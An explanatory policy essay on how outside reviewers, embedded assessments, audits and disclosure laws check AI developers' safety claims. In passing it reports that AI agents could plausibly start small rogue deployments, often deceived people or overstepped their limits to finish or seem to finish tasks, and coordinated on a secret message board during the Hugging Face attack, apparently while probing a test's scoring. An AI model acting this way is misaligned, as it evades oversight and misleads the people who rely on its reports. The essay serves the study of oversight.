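A developer that won't publish its evidence can show it privately to outside reviewers, who then tell the public what they conclude. METR's *Featured Research* lists three such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026, and other organisations have begun similar work. How far readers can rely on a reviewer depends on what the company lets the reviewer see, whether it can block or edit the review, and whether the reviewer has reasons to be lenient.

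### A conclusion that outlived its evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used the model.

For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to material that Anthropic hadn't published. It also drew on an earlier review, for which it had seen five passages cut from a public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The updated review contains no specific redactions requested by Anthropic.

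In May, METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about overall risk, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

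METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had seen only the report. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field. That absence of public reports is useful evidence only because anyone can use the model.

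Someone who read only METR's verdict would have learned that it agreed with Anthropic, but would have missed the more useful finding that Anthropic's evidence couldn't support its reassuring conclusion. An outsider who saw only a summary of the survey could hardly have caught the miscounted answer. METR published a second version of its review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

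METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Four companies in one report

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving.

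METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They couldn't have made it robust enough to survive a determined effort to shut it down, though METR expected this to change within months. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

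None of the four companies could veto METR's public report. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the company to approve the non-public facts that would appear in the public version, and sent all four a draft a week before publication for information only. The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

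That statement covers less than it seems to. METR decided which redactions were important, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details that it didn't consider important enough to flag. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

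Any company could also have left the project without the public learning of it, if it did so before approving the use of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end but not whether any others dropped out. The problem of silence from disclosure theory applies here too, because readers could not distinguish a company that left over a private report it disliked from one that METR never approached.

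METR published all these limits itself, which is a good reason to trust the rest of the report. It also judged the arrangement better than earlier ones, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. But five weeks later, METR (2026) noted in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

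After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research into its offices to investigate what its agents had done. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators planned to stay two days but stayed six, because they needed to clear up questions and fix weaknesses in earlier drafts. On site, they could ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and they obtained a fuller set of transcripts than they had first received.

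The reviewers couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There was also far too much material for a few people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In their report, they concluded that one of the agents' main motives was a wish to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

The evidence of motive came from records that only OpenAI held. The investigators could not see the infrastructure directly, so they had limited means of confirming that the set of records was complete.

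### A review without private access

In the fourth case, the reviewers saw almost nothing that the public couldn't. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme against the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review of it by six people, who each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. Google DeepMind clarified one point before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

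The safety case has two steps. First, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and its circumstances). Second, tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers criticized the first step, which partly depends on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. They found little evidence for the premise beyond an analogy, and they offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

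The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike example meets that definition, but the Knight Capital example does not, which makes it weaker evidence. Both were accidents, so they show that a harmful change can get past ordinary checks, which casts doubt on the need for exceptional stealth.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no definition of severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers had to supply one. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release the model. Someone with private access could probably have settled the last two questions in an afternoon.

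This shows that outsiders with no special access can find serious gaps in an argument if the developer publishes all of it, not just the verdict. The reviewers praise Google DeepMind for doing so. The gaps they found do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm.

### Embedded assessments

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators more than documents. They work inside the company, with access similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work. METR first tried this in March 2026, when one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. The researcher found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, one of which METR thought would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

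Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries have done this for a long time. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and bank examiners maintain a permanent presence at the largest American banks. Among the design choices the paper sets out is how much the public should learn, and the options lead to very different places for a reader:

| What the public gets | What a reader can conclude |
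|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, although the company may still fix the problems that evaluators find |
| A statement that the review took place | Somebody looked, and may or may not have found trouble |
| A summary report | The evaluators reached a verdict, which the reader has to take on trust |
| A detailed report | The evaluators reached a verdict, and the reader can examine much of the evidence for it |

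Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would publish a response saying which recommendations it would adopt. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, and to a government body if nothing else worked.

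The paper also sets out why a company might refuse. Evaluators could overhear trade secrets, and their notes could end up in court. A federal judge, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as the assessments are voluntary, only the companies that take part run these risks, which could discourage the more careful ones. Companies that choose when to invite reviewers may also pick times when they expect a good result.

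Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised embedded assessments since September, and have agreed to different terms:

| | Anthropic with METR (October 2026) | OpenAI with Apollo Research (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Particular claims, models and periods agreed in advance |
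| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can redact evidence for them |
| Protection for readers | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

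CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms of METR's access and adds that Anthropic doesn't offer them to everyone. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has a lower tier of access and needs the company's approval to publish. A reader who sees that outside experts reviewed both chapters might reasonably but wrongly assume that they were all equally free to criticise.

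Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models, will look for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control of them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an employee's warning left no written trace, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified point.

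Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluators' right to publicly explain the limits on their work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. This right is valuable because readers who know what the evaluators couldn't check can discount their conclusions accordingly.

OpenAI has three other assessors. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of its kind. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choices but argues that the assessors' access falls well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged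 in September. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

### Cotra's case for evidence first

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, objected in September to the talk of "verifying" what AI companies say. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that an auditor needs a precise claim to check, and that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. No company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, because a company's training may simply have taught its models to do well on the tests.

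She concludes that outsiders should first help produce much more evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risks and finding ways to test them. They should then publish as much of that evidence as they can, a norm she calls evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra gives three reasons. Companies would learn how their rivals handle the same problems, which is hard to do privately because of social and legal barriers. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, could join the debate about safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If a reviewer reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the reviewer was thorough or overly friendly, so companies can hire the friendly ones.

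Cotra offers the Hugging Face investigation as a reasonable attempt. METR published an appendix on its methods, and she says a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. She concedes that METR shared neither its code nor its prompts. That omission matters more than it would in most studies because the investigators relied on AI agents for so much of the reading, and the prompts told the agents what to look for.

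Six weeks later METR fell further short of the standard. It had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to internal data and staff, to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that the models were improving 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that, after Anthropic's redactions, the report didn't achieve evidence transparency and the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

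METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Cotra wants readers to interpret this kind of evidence for themselves. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing.

METR's private access added more about the cause of the acceleration than about its size. Anthropic's own system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had already given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was close to that, at 1.9 times with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and was higher because it included unreleased models. METR was also confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up, and most of the evidence for that kind of claim is held inside the company.

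### The case for auditing anyway

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal discussed at the start, argues that publishing more can't solve the problem by itself, because many of the relevant details are properly confidential and most people couldn't interpret them anyway. It proposes that independent auditors check AI developers' safety and security claims against internal evidence, so that the public can rely on them as investors rely on an accountant who has read a company's ledgers.

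An auditor's opinion is only as good as the access behind it, so *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" that would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
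| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If the assurance levels in the table are right, no review to date, including METR's long stay at Anthropic, could have ruled out that the company was deliberately misleading its reviewers.

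Auditors would also look beyond individual models to things such as information security and how the company makes safety decisions. Unlike published system cards, their findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, since a conclusion about a model can become misleading within days or weeks.

The proposal and Cotra's essay disagree less than they seem to. Some of what companies say is specific enough to check now. METR, for example, was able to determine whether Anthropic had counted its survey answers correctly. Cotra's objection applies to broad claims that have no agreed standard, such as the claim that the risk of losing control is very low. Accountants can audit a balance sheet because accounting rules specify what belongs on it. The proposal would measure developers against their own policies, regulations and the industry's best practices, but a company with an undemanding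 policy could easily pass such an audit.

One clear advantage of verification over evidence transparency is that it can go ahead when publishing the evidence would do harm. If Anthropic is right that the details it cut from METR's report would have helped other developers go faster, a trusted reviewer's verdict is the most the public can safely have on that question. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is right, because it withheld the evidence they would need.

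The 48 people credited on the auditing proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to carry out the audits. Cotra's employer would do much of the evidence-gathering she calls for. That doesn't make either argument wrong, but acting on either would give a larger role to the kind of work its supporters do.

### How independent the reviewers are

In the earlier example, a developer published only the most reassuring of three results, leaving the reader with an 11% chance that the model had the dangerous ability. If a reviewer saw all three results and vouched that every one was reassuring, that chance would fall to 0.3%. Even a small doubt about the reviewer's independence can remove much of the value of such a review.

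Suppose that one reviewer in ten is so eager to please that they will vouch for any developer with at least one reassuring result. Out of 1,000 models, about 11 with the ability and 605 without it would then get a reviewer's approval, so the reader should put the chance that an approved model has the ability at 1.8%, nearly seven times as high as before. If half of all reviewers were like this, the chance would be 6.7%. An approval would still be useful, but relying on it would be much closer to taking the developer's word.

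METR is the reviewer most readers will meet. It accepts no payment for this work, though it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free. The paper also lists 15 evaluations of particular models or groups of models since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with developers and the other three, all of DeepSeek or Qwen models, without any company's involvement.

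Developers decide whether to invite a reviewer, and usually which one. Under their policies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI uses them "when available and feasible", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Such phrases were one reason 12 companies scored poorly when researchers graded their safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

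Some reviewers have closer ties to the companies. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing may be a sign of independence, as Mowshowitz suggests. But a company that a developer has tried to buy, and that works primarily for that developer's staff, isn't in the same position as an auditor.

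*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several remedies, including the following:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers.
- Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, would have to wait before taking the new job.
- A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

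Long stays inside a company also create a risk that evaluators will come to see things as their hosts do. Charnock et al. suggest having the evaluators' off-site colleagues review the findings from time to time.

Rules about payment would help with for-profit auditors, but METR's experience suggests that the main problem is reviewers' dependence on developers for access. METR took no payment for the *Frontier Risk Report*, but it still let companies withdraw quietly and hesitated to contest redactions because it needed future access. A reviewer has a reason to be tactful whenever a developer can end its access. A legal right of access or a law requiring audits would weaken that reason, though a developer that could still choose its auditor would keep some influence.

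## Laws that require evaluation results to be published

Several governments have passed laws that require AI developers to publish evaluation results. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since August 2026. These laws determine whether a developer must report and, in most cases, when. Developers still make most of the other choices, and none of the laws requires a full public list of the tests a developer ran.

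### California, New York and Illinois

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

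AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which requires such a company to publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds, tests models against them and applies safeguards. By the day it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, the company must also publish a transparency report. The report has to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that covers these points meets the reporting requirement.

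The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A model must be foreseeably likely to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law excludes information that people could get in similar form elsewhere, so it uses roughly the same comparison as an uplift study.

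For models that they use only internally, companies instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries, so journalists can't use it to obtain them.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A company may cut trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can. It must also keep the uncut text for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions later.

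New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the state scaled back developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law almost word for word on transparency reports.

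New York's law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, which could matter more than the penalties. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. It could presumably require a list of tests, or the number of attempts behind each score, without new legislation.

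Illinois's SB 315 became law on July 6, 2026. According to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing such legislation but had so far been unwilling. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make developers easier to compare.

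The law also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. It sees unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, although the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The company then has 30 days to publish the audit report, with redactions. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe, but because the audit covers compliance with the reporting duties and the ban on misleading statements, it could catch a summary that misdescribes the underlying results.

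All three laws require smaller companies that train frontier models to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists these for New York. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller companies, but the penalty clauses name only large developers.

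### The EU's rules

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. That threshold is a tenth of the American states'. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

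A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance some other way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before they put a model on the market (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The required contents address many criticisms of system cards. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires a developer to justify its judgement that the risk is acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more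 if the AI Office asks. Testers must also match the state of the art in elicitation.

The public gets much less information than officials do. Signatories publish a summarised version of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The published version needs only a high-level description of the results. Europe asks for better evidence than California does, but nearly all of it goes to officials.

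The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

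### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so an outsider who thinks a company has broken it can't get a regulator or court to enforce it.

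| Instrument | What the public gets | What officials get | Maximum penalty for a false or misleading statement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results with each release | Confidential summaries on internal use, and serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
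| Illinois SB 315 | The same in machine-readable form, and a redacted audit report each year | The same as New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A high-level summary, where necessary for managing risk | A detailed Model Report before the model goes on sale | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for misleading the Commission | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
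| White House Accord | Nothing it can legally demand | Nothing they can legally demand | None | Signed September 29, 2026 |

### Which kinds of selective reporting the rules stop

The state laws deal best with late reports. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in 2025, it argued that the model was only a preview. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google's argument would therefore probably fail today if the model had used enough computing power to be covered by the law.

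The computing threshold also replaces part of the company's judgement about what counts as a frontier model. OpenAI relied on that judgement when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. But outsiders often don't know how much computing power went into a model, so they can't always tell whether the law covers it. California's legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether anyone but the developer can verify who is covered.

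Companies have more discretion over modified models, because each company explains in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. If GPT-5.4 Pro was only GPT-5.4 Thinking run several times, OpenAI hadn't modified the model and may not have needed to publish a separate system card.

| Practice | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
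|---|---|---|
| Publishing weeks after release | Banned for covered models | The AI Office must have its report before release, but the public summary has no such deadline |
| Giving a verdict without the method | Allowed | Allowed in public, but the AI Office gets the details and random samples |
| Running several tests and publishing the best result | Allowed if the tests fall outside the framework and the report isn't misleading | Harder to hide from the AI Office, but the public can't check |
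| Testing with weak elicitation | No rule | Testers must match the state of the art |
| Keeping a dangerous model inside the company | Allowed, with a confidential summary to the state | The report is due only when the model goes on sale |

How much the state laws limit selective publication depends on two pieces of wording. A company must summarise assessments "conducted pursuant to" its framework. On a strict reading, it must report in some form every test the framework requires, even if the result was alarming, but can leave out tests its researchers ran outside the framework. Because the laws require only "summaries", the company also decides how much to say. It could report that its biological tests as a whole fell below the threshold without giving any scores, numbers of attempts or safeguard settings.

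The ban on misleading statements is the only rule that might apply to the developer in the earlier example, which tested three variants and published the most reassuring result. If a company said its testing had found no significant risk but left out two alarming results, the attorney general could argue that the omission made the statement misleading. A company that published only its good score, without drawing a conclusion from it, would have a better defence.

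The attorney general would first need to know that the other results existed. The laws in California and Illinois, unlike New York's, protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer can't punish these employees for reporting a violation to the attorney general with reasonable cause, or use a contract to prevent such reports. They are the most likely source of evidence about hidden results because they know which tests the company ran. But California's new protections cover reports to officials and certain managers, not journalists, and an engineer who works on something else has to rely on older whistleblower laws.

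### The first disputes

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, critics accused OpenAI of breaking it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cyber capability, the level below Critical. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

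The dispute was about a promise OpenAI had written in its own framework, so any vagueness in the wording helped its defence. A company risks a fine mainly when its promises are precise. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which researchers found in many frameworks in 2025, are evasive and now also help protect companies legally. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

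The incidents of summer 2026 do not fit the law's definitions well. SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident", which usually means a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal involved none of these. The law also covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to meeting this definition, since they coordinated on a secret message board, but OpenAI was testing their hacking ability at the time, and lawyers could dispute whether either condition was met.

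Even reported incidents would stay confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, beginning with a report due from January 1, 2027, so readers will not learn which company's model was involved in an incident.

Developers' documentation improved in 2026, notably at xAI, but causes other than the laws could explain this, such as press criticism, demands from business customers or the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can tell even less about the effect of Europe's law, because Model Reports go to the AI Office. They can count the system cards that California's law makes companies publish, but they can't count the Model Reports or see which ones the Commission found inadequate.

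### How medicine dealt with unpublished trials

Drug companies once had much the same freedom as AI developers to choose which results to publish. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company that wants to sell a drug to submit its trials, including those that never appear in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with more than 12,000 patients, to find what journal readers had missed.

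| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA considered only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about 32% more effective than the FDA's data did. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, so selective reporting exaggerated a real benefit.

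In addition to the studies that went unpublished, eleven trials that the FDA judged negative or questionable appeared in journals as successes, in some cases because researchers emphasised a different outcome from the one the trial was designed to measure. A rule that required every trial to be published, but let researchers choose the main result afterwards, would not have prevented this.

Registration addresses both problems. Before a trial begins, researchers publicly record that it exists and which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials that hadn't been registered before enrolling patients.

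*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All 25 later trials were registered in advance.

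Twelve of those later trials found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, as many as 14 of the 25 trials might have reported success. That is 56%, almost exactly the earlier rate.

The comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop. Ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved over the period, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry sponsorship nor the use of placebos explained the change.

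Requiring clinical trials to report their results seems to have been less effective than registration. A 2007 US law requires many trials to post results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. By then, the government had never fined anyone for missing the deadline. California's attorney general would have far fewer companies to monitor, but the example suggests that a reporting law can go unenforced for years.

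### What would carry over to AI

For a single planned test of one dangerous ability, registration would work much as it does in medicine. Before testing starts, the developer would record the test, the model version, the safeguards, the number of attempts, the main measure and the score that would cause alarm. If the plan is too sensitive to publish, the developer could publish a hash of it, as Anthropic did with its reports on software flaws, and show the plan to a regulator or reveal it later. In the earlier example, a reader who saw a reassuring result could then lower the estimated chance of a dangerous ability from 20% to 5%, rather than to 11%.

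Laws requiring publication could most easily start with uplift studies, because these are designed like clinical trials, with participants, a control group and a main outcome. Hong and colleagues registered their laboratory trial. Without registration, the encouraging signs on its secondary measures could easily have been reported as the main finding.

Other parts of the system would be hard to copy:

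- **Secret trial runs are cheap.** A drug trial needs hospitals, patients and consent forms, so many people know that it took place. A developer can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and register the "planned" test the next morning. Only the company's own logs would reveal this, so registration would need an auditor or regulator with the right to read them.
- **The model keeps changing.** A drug is the same compound on the last day of a trial as on the first. Developers test many versions during training, and a company that registers one version may release another. It could register a rule instead, such as a commitment to repeat the tests on the final version and report the last result before release.
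- **Some of the best testing has no plan.** Expert red-teamers follow up whatever looks odd, and a rule that discouraged this would make the public less safe. Medicine allows exploratory findings as long as researchers label them, and developers could do the same.
- **The bias can go either way.** Drug companies want the drug to work, but AI developers have mixed motives about hacking scores, so an auditor would have to look for selection in both directions.
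- **Nobody guards the gate.** Medical journals could enforce registration because researchers need to publish in them. A developer publishes its own system card and can sell a model that no journal would accept, so only a law or a large customer could impose an equivalent condition.

The FDA's files are probably a better model for AI than the register. Turner and colleagues could measure selective publication only because a regulator held the complete record and researchers could access it. No official body holds an equivalent record for AI. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, and the AI Office receives detailed reports that companies write after choosing what to test. If companies had to give a regulator a log of every dangerous capability test on each released model, including abandoned tests, someone could repeat Turner's analysis for AI in ten years. This would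 cost companies little because the log is already on their servers, and the public wouldn't need to see any dangerous questions.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

Industry critics of a draft of the EU Code argued that regular reports on how well a company was following its framework would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents. That complaint is fair if nobody reads the reports. It is weaker against SB 53, which accepts a system card the company would have published anyway and applies its main duties only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. Illinois's annual audits will cost developers more, but nobody will know how much until 2028.

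Other critics worry that companies will do the minimum. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", and a company could comply by publishing a few bland paragraphs with each model. Once the law sets a minimum, a developer that now publishes 200 pages might also see less reason to do so. The legislature tried to discourage this by encouraging companies to match or exceed the industry's best practice, but they can ignore that without penalty. New York's power to add requirements is a better safeguard, if the office that holds it has staff who can tell an informative report from an empty one.

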